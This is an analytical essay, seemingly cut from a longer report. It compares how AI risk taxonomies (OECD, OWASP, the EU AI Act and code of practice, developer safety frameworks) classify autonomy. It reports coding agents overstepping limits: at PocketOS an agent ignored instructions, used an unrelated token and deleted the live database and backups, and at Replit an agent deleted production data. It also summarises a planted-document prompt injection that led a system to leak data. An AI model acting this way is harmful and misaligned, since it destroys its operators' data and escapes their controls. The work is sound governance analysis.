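# Whether AI risk taxonomies should treat autonomy as a property of the model or of its deployment

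## Capability, granted autonomy and the purpose of a risk taxonomy

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI can cause harm into defined categories. Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers have all published them. Many include autonomy, roughly the degree to which an AI works without a person directing it, but they classify it differently. Some list it as a capability of the AI model, the trained network, alongside skills such as hacking or persuasion. Others list it as a feature of the deployment, alongside access rights and human oversight, and some record one value for the model and another for the deployment. The difference matters more now that companies use AI agents, which are models that software runs in a loop so that they can plan, act through tools, look at the result and continue.

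### One model, three configurations

Suppose a company that runs an online shop uses a coding agent to find and merge duplicate customer records in a database of orders, stock and customer accounts. The company could set this up in at least three ways with the same model. In configuration A, the agent changes the live database without asking anyone. In configuration B, it writes the same changes, but a person has to approve each one before it runs. In configuration C, it can read the database but not write to it, so it can only produce a report or a proposed script that somebody else may or may not run.

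How autonomous the agent is depends on how autonomy is defined. Autonomous capability is how much a system could do without human help if people let it. It is the same in A, B and C, because a model that can work through ten thousand records unaided still has that ability when its owner withholds a password.

Granted autonomy is how much people permit the system to do between points of human involvement. It covers both the interval between those points and the system's reach, meaning what it can do in that time. In A the agent may finish the whole job before anyone looks, while in B it may prepare one change. In C the agent could read all night with nobody watching, so it has a long interval but little reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two. It uses "autonomy" for the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user,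 and "agency" for the agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which a small set of tools restricts. Its example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, through large volumes of sums. On those terms C could well be more autonomous than B.

Approval also differs from reversibility. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the levels of Feng and colleagues for regulated industries, treats whether an action needs a person's consent as part of the autonomy design, and whether it can be undone as a property of the action. If the shop has no backup, a wrong deletion is as permanent in B as in A.

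Finally, exercised autonomy is how much the system does on its own in practice. It can be less than the autonomy granted. In A, the agent might find two accounts with the same email address but different surnames and stop to ask which to keep, although nothing requires it to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports something close to this for Claude Code, the company's coding product. It measures how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases); in 11%, it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting.

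People shape exercised autonomy too. An employee in configuration B who has clicked "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon may no longer be reading what the agent proposes. B would then still require approval, but in practice the agent would be working unsupervised. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

### One word for several things

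In ordinary speech, "autonomy" can refer to any of the three quantities, and much of the dispute over taxonomies starts there. Researchers' definitions divide along similar lines. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. The scales they collect measure it by the tasks the agent performs, by the agent's role towards the user, or by the role that remains for the user. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as a "capability boundary", the most complex class of tasks that the agent completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. It finds this boundary by sorting tasks by complexity and computing the agent's success rate at each level, regardless of whether the agent needs approval to act. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent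 Systems* (2026) defines autonomy almost entirely by approval, so an agent with low autonomy is one that pauses for it at frequent checkpoints. Under the capability boundary, the shop's model would have the same level of autonomy in all three configurations, whereas the glossary's definition would separate A from B.

This confusion also affects survey data. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked staff "Can the agent execute actions?" Of 33 respondents, 32 ticked at least one kind of execution, such as editing files or running commands. Their answers do not show whether they used these abilities or only had them available, or how closely anyone supervised the agent. An employee working under configuration B could truthfully tick one of these options even though the agent changes nothing without consent. Answers to a single-choice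 item with ten respondents were more mixed. One reported unsupervised execution, three reported execution with approval, two answered no and four were unsure.

A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from its ability to do so. The shop's model is able to delete a table, but it may or may not tend to do so before asking. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, counts misalignment with human intent and a lack of reliable performance as propensities.

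An affordance is something the surroundings let a system do, such as run code or send payments. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) applies it to what a technology makes possible, or rules out, for a particular actor in a particular setting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, classes capabilities and propensities as "intrinsic" factors, and the deployment context, affordances and permissions as "extrinsic" ones. Permissions are the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. In the shop, A and B have the same affordance, a connection that can write to the live database, but different permissions for using it, while C has no such connection.

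This vocabulary is not settled either. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" to mean the actions a system can autonomously execute with its tools and resources, and "affordances" to mean its components and design. By this definition, the agent in C lacks the capability to change the database, even though it contains the same model that changes the database in A.

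Even the autonomy an agent has been granted can be hard to determine. In April 2026 Jer Crane, who was building a small software company called PocketOS, gave a routine task to an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task concerned a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). It then deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive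 commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

An instruction works only if the model follows it, which is a matter of propensity, whereas a permission that other software enforces holds whatever the model does. At PocketOS, the instructions allowed the agent very little and the token allowed it a great deal, so an assessor could have concluded that the company had granted it either low or high autonomy.

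### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Anthropic divides an agent into four components and describes each as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. This division helps show where A, B and C differ.

| Part | What it is | In the shop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | The same in A, B and C | The developer that trained it |
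| Harness | The software and instructions that run the model in a loop, call its tools and enforce limits | Holds each change for approval in B | The maker of the coding product, through defaults that customers can often alter |
| Tools | The services and functions the model can call | A database client, with or without write commands | The tool's maker, and the company that switches it on |
| Environment | Where the agent runs, and the files and systems within its reach | The live database, the backups, any stored passwords | The company that runs the shop |

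Some products let the user decide much of this. In Anthropic's own applications, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For writing to the database, those settings correspond to A, B and C.

Several firms often control the parts between them. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor supplied the product around it, and the token was in PocketOS's own files. In other cases, one firm controls more than one part. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and the Claude Code harness. By default, the harness requires the user to approve each action, but experienced users often turn this requirement off. In such a product, the customer can change the level of autonomy that the developer chose as the default.

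The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers different obligations. A provider develops a model or a system and makes it available, and a deployer puts it to use. In the example, the model's developer and the maker of the coding product are both providers, and the shop is a deployer. The Act also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is the model together with its harness, tools and environment as people use it, but the boundary between the two is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definitions of the two terms. For neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and architecture, and that the system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that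 handles inputs and outputs. Under that definition, the approval step in B is part of the system.

At least one court has already had to make the distinction. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which the court found the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, guilty of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than with the underlying model, reasoning that components added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour.

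### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, or a state from which harm can follow. An agent with write access to a live database is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* sorts formal definitions of harm and risk into two families. The product-safety family includes the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with fundamental rights. The organisational family includes ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. For the shop, lost orders are a harm under the product-safety definition, while risk under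 the organisational definition also includes the chance that the agent finishes the clean-up a week early. The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, also belongs to the organisational family, though it defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

Leone de Castris also includes a step before the hazard, called the risk source. This step includes autonomy, in a layer that covers how a system interacts with its surroundings, while damage to property is listed as a hazard. Other writers would call autonomy itself a hazard. Two taxonomies can therefore seem to differ more than they do, because one lists causes and the other lists their effects.

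### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy can be used first as a checklist. A company about to give an agent access to its database can go through the categories to find risks it would otherwise miss, then assign each risk an owner and choose safeguards. After an incident, shared categories let investigators compare it with others. The OECD incident monitor files the PocketOS deletion under economic and reputational harm, names real estate and IT infrastructure as the industries, and lists businesses and consumers as the affected parties. A researcher could use that entry directly to study damage by industry, but would have to go back to the press reports to study approval steps, because those fields don't cover what the agent had permission to do.

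Where a taxonomy places autonomy is contentious because taxonomies are used to assign owners and choose safeguards. Each category groups things with a common cause, which usually only some people can change. If the shop's risk register lists "unapproved changes to live data" under model capabilities, this suggests that the owner should be the model's provider, who can test the model, retrain it or hold back its release. Listing the same risk under deployment configuration (the choice of tools, permissions, approval steps, environment and users) suggests that the owner should be the shop, which can withdraw write access the same day.

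Remedies can be applied to the deployment or to the model. Fortune (2025) reported that after an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production data in July 2025, the company introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and built a "planning-only" mode. These changes were all made outside the model. Anthropic changes the model itself by putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume, which a business deploying Claude could not do itself.

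Rules can assign a risk to an owner in advance. The European Commission chapter applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems. Providers are therefore responsible for assessing the risk sources on its list, even those that a customer will later determine, although they are also asked to consider the software into which others may build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Misplacement is this kind of mismatch, where a risk is recorded under the model although the deployment determines it, or the reverse.

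There are three positions on whether autonomy belongs to the model or to its deployment. The first treats it as a property of the model, on the grounds that the ability to work unaided comes from training and stays with the model wherever it is used. Feng and colleagues treat it as a property of the deployment, a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capabilities. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, would record both, with one level for what an agent can technically do and another for what an organisation authorises it to do, just as an employee may be able to do a job but still need a signature first.

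## Where hazard and risk taxonomies place autonomy

Few taxonomies state whether autonomy belongs to the model or to its deployment. A reader has to infer this from the category a taxonomy puts autonomy in, how it defines that category and what it classifies, which may be models, whole systems, written descriptions of risks or past incidents. The shop's agent uses the same model whether it can change the live database freely (configuration A), needs approval for each change (B) or can only read (C). An entry that differs between the three must therefore record something about the deployment.

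### Autonomy as a capability, access as an affordance

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how likely a chain of events is and how bad its outcome would be. To find these chains, assessors work through a taxonomy that sorts the "aspects" of an AI system into four top-level categories. Capabilities are the system's abilities to perform tasks or functions. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in biology or cybersecurity. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system function and interact with its environment. Impact domains are what the harm affects, whether individuals, society or the biosphere.

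Each category divides into groups, and each group into aspects. Autonomy is an aspect in the Agency group, under Capability, alongside Situational Awareness and Persistence of Intent. Programmatic Tool Use is also under Capability, in the Environment Interaction group, while Tool Accessibility and Access Control are under Affordance. An agent's skill in using a database client therefore falls under Capability and the client's presence under Affordance, much as Stix and colleagues separate intrinsic from extrinsic factors.

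*A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, from PRA for AI, lists Autonomy as an aspect without defining it, and so does the project's website. An assessor has to infer the meaning from context, which suggests that Autonomy is an ability. The website describes capabilities as inherent and gives agency as an example, and the paper mentions "capabilities like autonomy and memory" in passing. On that reading, the shop's agent gets the same Autonomy entry in A, B and C, and any difference has to appear under Affordance.

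The framework includes calibration tables that rate aspects from 1 to 9, and such a scale might have settled the definition. The paper prints the table for World Model Richness, which runs from no meaningful ability to model the world to a self-contained world model that humans cannot access. But PRA for AI lists the calibration tables among the upcoming features of its assessment workbook, whose current release dates from November 2024.

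"Autonomy" also appears twice under Impact Domain, in "Autonomy & Agency" for individuals and "Collective Autonomy & Governance" for society. Both refer to people's autonomy, which an AI system might reduce. Anyone searching for "autonomy" in a risk register built on this taxonomy will need to separate the two meanings by hand.

The placement under Capability makes more sense given the framework's distinction between hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The framework treats the second kind as likely to do more harm. A system that can plan and carry out an attack without help is dangerous because of what it can do, and its operator may be the attacker. The shop's problem is mostly incompetence, since the agent mistakes two customers for the same person. The shop is also tiny by the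 framework's standards, since its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage.

### Where to file a password

If the shop gives its agent a database password with write access, the obvious place to record it is Access Control. Tool Accessibility could also fit, because the password makes the database client useful. An assessor who thinks of permissions as part of what the system can do might well choose World Accessibility, which is in the Environment Interaction group on the capability side, so the same permission could fall under two top categories.

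Wisakanto and colleagues allow some overlap between categories because real risks are interconnected, and because they would rather have an assessor encounter the same hazard twice than miss it.

An example in their paper shows how easily a deployment setting can be classified as a capability. In the example, a system answers questions from a store of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, while handling a routine query, the system retrieves the document and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The paper traces this risk to the capability Autonomous Data Management, specifically to the operation that lets outside documents into the store. Yet the company running such a system can usually switch that operation off without changing the model.

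Double filing does limited damage to the results because the report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, not the sum. Assessors choose a severity level and a likelihood level for each scenario, and a table converts the pair into a risk level. If someone enters the shop's deletion scenario twice, the overall maximum stays the same, but the high risk level appears in two rows. A manager will probably think of the model on seeing it beside Agency, and of passwords on seeing it beside Operational Affordance.

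The framework's bottleneck analysis can separate these contributions. The assessor raises one aspect to its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. If access stays read-only, as in C, a more autonomous agent could write a longer or more misleading report, but it could not delete an order. The agent could delete one with its current abilities if its access were raised to the level of A. The analysis also covers ways that people might reconfigure the system, so an assessor looking at B would have to consider the possibility that the shop will turn approval off.

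B is harder to place because none of the aspects has a name that suggests an approval step. Access Control comes closest, but the agent in B may hold the same password as the agent in A. The interval component of granted autonomy has no aspect of its own.

Risk pathways connect the categories. Each pathway starts from a source aspect (a capability, an area of knowledge or an affordance), passes through intermediate steps and ends in an impact domain. Source aspects can combine, as in one of the paper's examples, where advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system together make a sophisticated attack possible, but no two would be enough.

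Assessors estimate the likelihood of a pathway step by step. The paper's simplified formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. For an accident at the shop, the same approach would give:

P(lost record) = P(agent proposes a wrong merge) × P(the merge runs, if proposed) × P(nobody can undo it, if it runs)

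The first factor depends largely on the model. The second is 1 in A, the reviewer's error rate in B, and close to 0 in C unless an employee runs the proposed script without reading it. The third depends on backups. Suppose, for illustration, that one merge in a thousand is wrong, that the reviewer catches nine wrong merges in ten, and that there is no backup. Any single record then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in A and 1 in 10,000 in B. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for the number of opportunities, and over ten thousand records these rates mean about ten damaged records in A and one in B. Someone who works through the pathway this way will find the approval step, which the list of aspects does not mention and which someone who only scans the list may miss.

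### Autonomy outside the model

The OECD (2022) framework for classifying AI systems treats autonomy separately from the model. It has five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. The AI Model dimension includes whether the model is universal or tailored to one user's data. Task & Output includes "action autonomy", which covers how autonomous the system's actions are and what role humans play. The shop's agent would therefore have the same entries under AI Model in all three configurations but different entries under action autonomy.

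The OECD designed the framework for policymakers who need to characterise systems "deployed in specific contexts". It covers an undeployed model only as a component of some future system. The OECD therefore did not have to decide whether a trained network can be autonomous in itself, which limits what one can conclude from where the framework places autonomy.

A 2022 OECD presentation of the framework lists who is involved in each dimension, including developers and modellers for AI Model, system integrators for Task & Output, and system operators for Economic Context. Under this scheme, questions about the shop's approval step would go to whoever built the agent into the shop's systems, which could be the maker of the coding product, the shop's own technical staff, or both.

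According to the OECD, operators often plan and design a system, then monitor it after deployment, checking its recommendations and its effects, intended or not. An operator would be the first to notice that employees in B have stopped reading what they approve. So the framework records the shop's approval rule in one dimension and associates the people who could see it failing with another.

The OECD includes some criteria, such as the scale of a dataset, on the condition that objective and consistent information is available. It sets no such condition for action autonomy, and for all but two systems in an OECD survey test, a majority of respondents classified action autonomy accurately. Coding agents may be harder to classify. If users can set approval separately for each kind of action and change the settings from day to day, a single autonomy classification will not describe the system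 well.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security weaknesses, also places agency outside the model. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes agency as the ability to call functions or connect to other systems, which a developer grants to a system built on a large language model (LLM). The weakness is that the system can then take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong or manipulated. OWASP counts this as the same weakness whatever caused the model to malfunction, such as a hallucination, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a compromised agent elsewhere in the system.

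OWASP gives three root causes. Excessive functionality means the tools can do things the job does not need, as when a document reader can also delete documents. Excessive permissions means the tools have more rights on other systems than the job needs. In OWASP's example, which is close to the shop's situation, an extension meant only to read data connects to a database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete. Excessive autonomy means the application carries out high-impact actions without independent verification or approval.

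Configuration A has the third fault if merging customer records counts as high-impact. It may also have the second, such as if the agent's login also gives access to the payment tables. B adds approval, which addresses autonomy but doesn't change what the login can access. C removes write access, but a read-only login would still be excessive if it showed customers' home addresses to an agent that needs only names and emails. OWASP thus separates the two components of granted autonomy, reach and interval, and uses the word "autonomy" only for the interval.

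Whether an agent has excessive agency depends on its intended job. Write access is excessive for an agent that only recommends products, but an agent that merges records needs it. A model has no such job until someone gives it one, so excessive agency cannot be a property of the model alone, however capable the model is.

OWASP therefore recommends cutting tools and permissions to the minimum, asking a person to approve high-impact actions, and having the receiving system check authorisation rather than letting the LLM decide what is allowed. Logging and rate limits only reduce the damage. PocketOS, whose agent had found a powerful token, most needed the authorisation check.

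OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in the new edition of its list, published on 3 August 2026. Practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Akamai describes the new entry as still covering functionality, permissions and autonomy. OWASP has also linked the 2026 edition to a separate top ten for agentic applications.

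Wisakanto and colleagues use "agency" for a group of capabilities that includes autonomy, whereas OWASP uses it for something a developer grants, and treats autonomy as one way of granting too much. A risk register that combined the two lists under a heading such as "agency risks" would mix facts about the trained network with facts about database logins.

### A "model agency" that depends on tools

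In *The AI Risk Matrix*, Campbell and Siegel (2025) deliberately combine properties of the model and of its deployment in their treatment of autonomy. Campbell, a security manager at Scale AI, introduced the matrix in May 2024 with two axes: the user's intent (from benevolent to hostile) and the system's responsibility (from minor to catastrophic). The 2025 version adds a third axis, "Model Agency", with three tiers. Tools are reactive and bounded, agents pursue goals and adapt, and collectives are systems of many agents whose joint behaviour nobody designed.

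The article says the axis evaluates the AI's own capabilities. It also says a model's tier can change with its deployment, since a base model may be a tool but becomes an agent once it has access to web browsers and code interpreters. These statements are compatible only if "the AI" means the whole system, in which case "Model Agency" is a misleading name. The first tier also includes systems that manage calendars and process forms, even though they have access to other software, so access alone cannot turn a tool into an agent.

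The shop's three configurations are hard to tell apart on this axis. In each, the agent pursues a goal and adjusts as it goes, so it counts as an agent whether or not a person approves its changes. Human oversight is a criterion only for the top tier, where it is minimal or absent. Write access might count on the responsibility axis instead, because Campbell and Siegel rate access to financial systems or code as far riskier than correcting grammar. The same database connection could then raise the shop's score on two axes, while the approval step in B lowers neither score.

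This is a short company article offering a rough tool, and holding it to the standard of a technical taxonomy would be unfair. Its practical advice is sounder than its labels. Campbell and Siegel conclude that the greatest threats lie in the system around the model, and they warn that a simple authentication flaw can bypass all the safeguards trained into the model. But a security team that took the axis's name literally would ask the model's developer for a score, which the developer could not give without knowing which tools the team had connected.

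### Risk catalogues with no field for permission

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They classify each risk as its source document describes it, using two taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the current versions of both. The causal taxonomy records whether a risk comes from a decision or action of an AI system or of humans (entity), whether the outcome was expected (intent), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment (timing). The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

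A description of the shop's problem in configuration A ("an agent deletes valid customer records while removing duplicates") would be coded with AI as the entity, and as unintentional and post-deployment. In C, if an employee runs the agent's faulty script, the entity is arguably human. In B, the agent proposed the deletion and a person approved it, so a coder might choose AI, human or the category for ambiguous cases. The entity field therefore gives a slight indication of how much autonomy the agent was granted. But it doesn't record whether the actor had permission, so it would be the same for an agent whose owner let it act freely and one that got around a block.

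Of the two subdomains closest to autonomy, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers systems that "develop, access, or are provided with" capabilities that raise their potential for mass harm. The examples include deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, in which a system spreads copies of itself. Autonomy is not among them, although a system could hardly spread itself without a good deal of it. This subdomain seems to be about models, but the words "provided with" leave room for things that a deployer adds, since a user can provide a system with tools but not with new training.

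The other is "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems, as the shop does in A. But the harm it describes is that people feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their own lives. That would fit a shopkeeper who no longer understands the business better than one who has lost the order book. The shop's lost records would more naturally go under "Lack of capability or robustness".

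None of this is a serious defect for the repository's main purpose, which is to let people find and compare risks that others have described in inconsistent language. But researchers can't use its categories to count how many of the 1,725 risks depend on an agent acting without approval. They would have to read the original descriptions, many of which probably don't include this information.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers according to how much context the evaluator considers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) uses these layers in a prompt that has a language model classify risk descriptions. The capability layer covers a system's outputs and components, including factual errors and hazardous advanced capabilities. The human interaction layer covers effects on the user, such as overreliance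 and overtrust, and the quality of what people and AI produce together. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society and other larger systems in which the AI operates.

In the shop, a wrong merge is an output, so it belongs to the capability layer. In configuration B, an employee approves the merge without reading it, which is overtrust, so the same loss also involves the human interaction layer. The write permission has no obvious place, since it is neither an output nor an effect on a user. Someone using these layers would notice the approval step when it failed but might not record it while it worked.

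### Real disagreements and different subjects

The sharpest contrast among these schemes is mostly a difference in what they mean by "autonomy". Wisakanto and colleagues put autonomy under Capability, while the OECD puts it outside the AI Model dimension. Both classify systems, but the first scheme records autonomous capability and the second records granted autonomy. A risk manager could therefore fill in both without contradiction, and when the shop moves from A to B, only the OECD entry changes.

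The term "capability" can mislead in the same way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which codes 1,901 AI incidents, has a "capability" field in which coders record what the system did in each incident, choosing from eight options such as "estimate" and "generate". If the agent deletes records in A, coders base the entry on the deletion, but the same model in C could not have produced that incident. A reader who took the field as evidence of what models can do would underestimate any model that its users had tightly restricted.

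The schemes disagree about how to classify tools, such as a database that someone has connected to a model. Campbell and Siegel would count the connection towards the model's agency. OWASP treats it as functionality that a developer has granted, perhaps too generously. Wisakanto and colleagues would call it an affordance if they followed their definitions, or a capability if they followed their example of the document store. Different people would have to deal with the connection depending on which description is used.

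The taxonomies also disagree about whether human checks are part of an AI system's autonomy. The OECD and OWASP treat them as part of it. Human checks matter only for collectives in the Scale AI matrix and have no separate aspect in the aspect-oriented taxonomy. This disagreement seems more consequential, because human approval is often the easiest thing for a deployer to change and one of the easiest to lose without anyone noticing.

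In the last column of the table below, only the OECD's entry comes from a statement about who is involved. The others are inferences from each scheme's definitions and remedies.

| Taxonomy | Place given to autonomy | Unit classified | Implied owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Capability, in the group Agency; tools and access control under Affordance | AI system, including ways people might reconfigure it | Developer for autonomy; whoever configures the system for access |
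| OECD | Task & Output, as "action autonomy" | AI system deployed in a specific context | System integrator |
| OWASP | One of three causes of excessive agency | Application built on a language model | Developer of the application |
| Campbell and Siegel | "Model Agency" axis, which changes with deployment | Model in name, system in practice | Unclear |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | No field; traces in "entity" and two subdomains | Written description of a risk | None |
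| Weidinger and colleagues' layers, as in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* | No layer of its own; overtrust under human interaction | Written description of a risk | None |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | "Capability" records what the system did | Incident | None |

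## The case for treating autonomy as a property of the model

Most of the case for treating autonomy as a property of the model comes from regulators and AI developers. They attach duties to their categories, so they have more at stake in how autonomy is classified than someone compiling a risk catalogue. They also tend to make decisions about a model before anyone knows who will use it or which tools it will get.

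### Autonomy as a criterion in EU law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that comes from capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The European Commission can designate other models if it finds that their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

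Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider when it designates a model. One is how the model performs in capability benchmarks and evaluations, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Recital 111 also mentions autonomy and tools. In its guidance on agents, the Commission adds that the autonomy or tool use of the underlying model "can be decisive" for designation. The model behind the shop's coding agent would therefore have the same level of autonomy in configurations A, B and C, and the shop could not change the designation by withdrawing write access.

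Tools fit this list less well, because a trained network has no access to them until somebody connects them. The Commission could count the tools that a provider offers with its model, but it could hardly count the shop's own database client. The recital also mentions the number of business and end users, which depends on adoption. The criteria are reasons to supervise a provider more closely, and only some of them describe the trained network.

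The European Parliament (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it mainly changed deadlines and supervisory powers and kept the risk-based approach. One change affects who oversees autonomy. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that since 27 July, the EU's AI Office has had sole responsibility for overseeing a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. A company that makes both a model and its harness would then have one supervisor for the model's abilities and the default approval settings. Supervision of the two remains separate when one firm trains the model and another builds the coding product, as with PocketOS.

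The Act also uses the word "autonomy" for systems. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in a guide by LegalAIR, covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Annex XIII shows that legislators thought a model's autonomy was worth assessing, but not that they thought autonomy belonged only to models.

### Two entries in the code of practice

The Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's code of practice describes how providers can meet these duties. It covers models, not systems, and its Appendix 1 sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances.

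Autonomy appears in two of these groups. The capabilities include the ability to operate autonomously, alongside long-term planning and tool use, which corresponds to autonomous capability. The affordances include the level of human oversight, which corresponds to granted autonomy, and the appendix lists the degree of model autonomy as an example of it. The shop's approval step would fall under granted autonomy, as would its choice to connect the agent to the live database, since access to tools is also an affordance.

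A provider can test for only the first entry, by giving the model long jobs and counting how many it finishes. For the second, it has to estimate how customers will set up their agents and how many will turn approval off. So although the code regulates only models, it evidently assumes that a provider cannot assess a model's risk without some idea of how it will be deployed.

### Thresholds for models, safeguards for their use

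The leading developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to further safeguards or review. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) had a category called "model autonomy". Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself.

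Both companies later replaced these broad categories with narrower ones. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tracks AI self-improvement and moves "long-range autonomy" to a list of topics that need more research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision has thresholds for models that could speed up or automate AI research, and for models whose reasoning could help them undermine human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also records a new threshold for automating AI research and development. It discusses misaligned models in high-stakes settings under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1".

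These thresholds apply to the model. A model's ability to automate a research team's work does not depend on whether any customer has asked it to, and once a model reaches the threshold, the company can't bring it back below by telling customers to require approval for its actions.

Anthropic uses the thresholds to decide when it needs to worry about a model, but many of its safeguards concern deployment. Its report covers the monitoring of internal use, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), classifiers that block certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic also assesses use inside the company separately from use by customers, and judges catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment to be less likely when customers are using the models. So it gives the same models two risk estimates, depending on who is using them and under what controls.

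### A scale that starts from capacity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy more explicitly, as a capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on six levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. The "principal" in their scale is the person or organisation that directs the agent.

| Level | What the system can do |
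|---|---|
| A.0 | Act only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Carry out a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
| A.2 | Carry out a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over |
| A.3 | Do most tasks independently, but rely on the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | Do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
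| A.5 | Do all tasks without oversight or control |

They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo self-driving car at A.4. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's influence is contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

Tools and surroundings belong to a different dimension, "efficacy". This combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 everywhere, and one with comprehensive control over a physical environment scores E.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. On this approach, moving the shop's agent from A to C lowers its efficacy and leaves its autonomy alone, which is what a supporter of the model position would want. (The exact efficacy score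 is harder to determine. The three kinds of environment are simulated, physical and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people, and a live database that an agent edits directly is none of these.)

But the levels partly reflect how an agent is supervised, as well as its capacity. An agent may rely on a person for critical decisions because it would get them wrong, or because its owner insists on being asked. The shop's agent in configuration B fits A.3 for the second reason, even if the same model would reach A.4 in configuration A. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that higher autonomy requires less frequent or weaker oversight. That is true of granted autonomy, but removing the reviewer doesn't make the shop's model more able. They acknowledge that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment, although they make this point about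 efficacy.

### Capability as an upper bound

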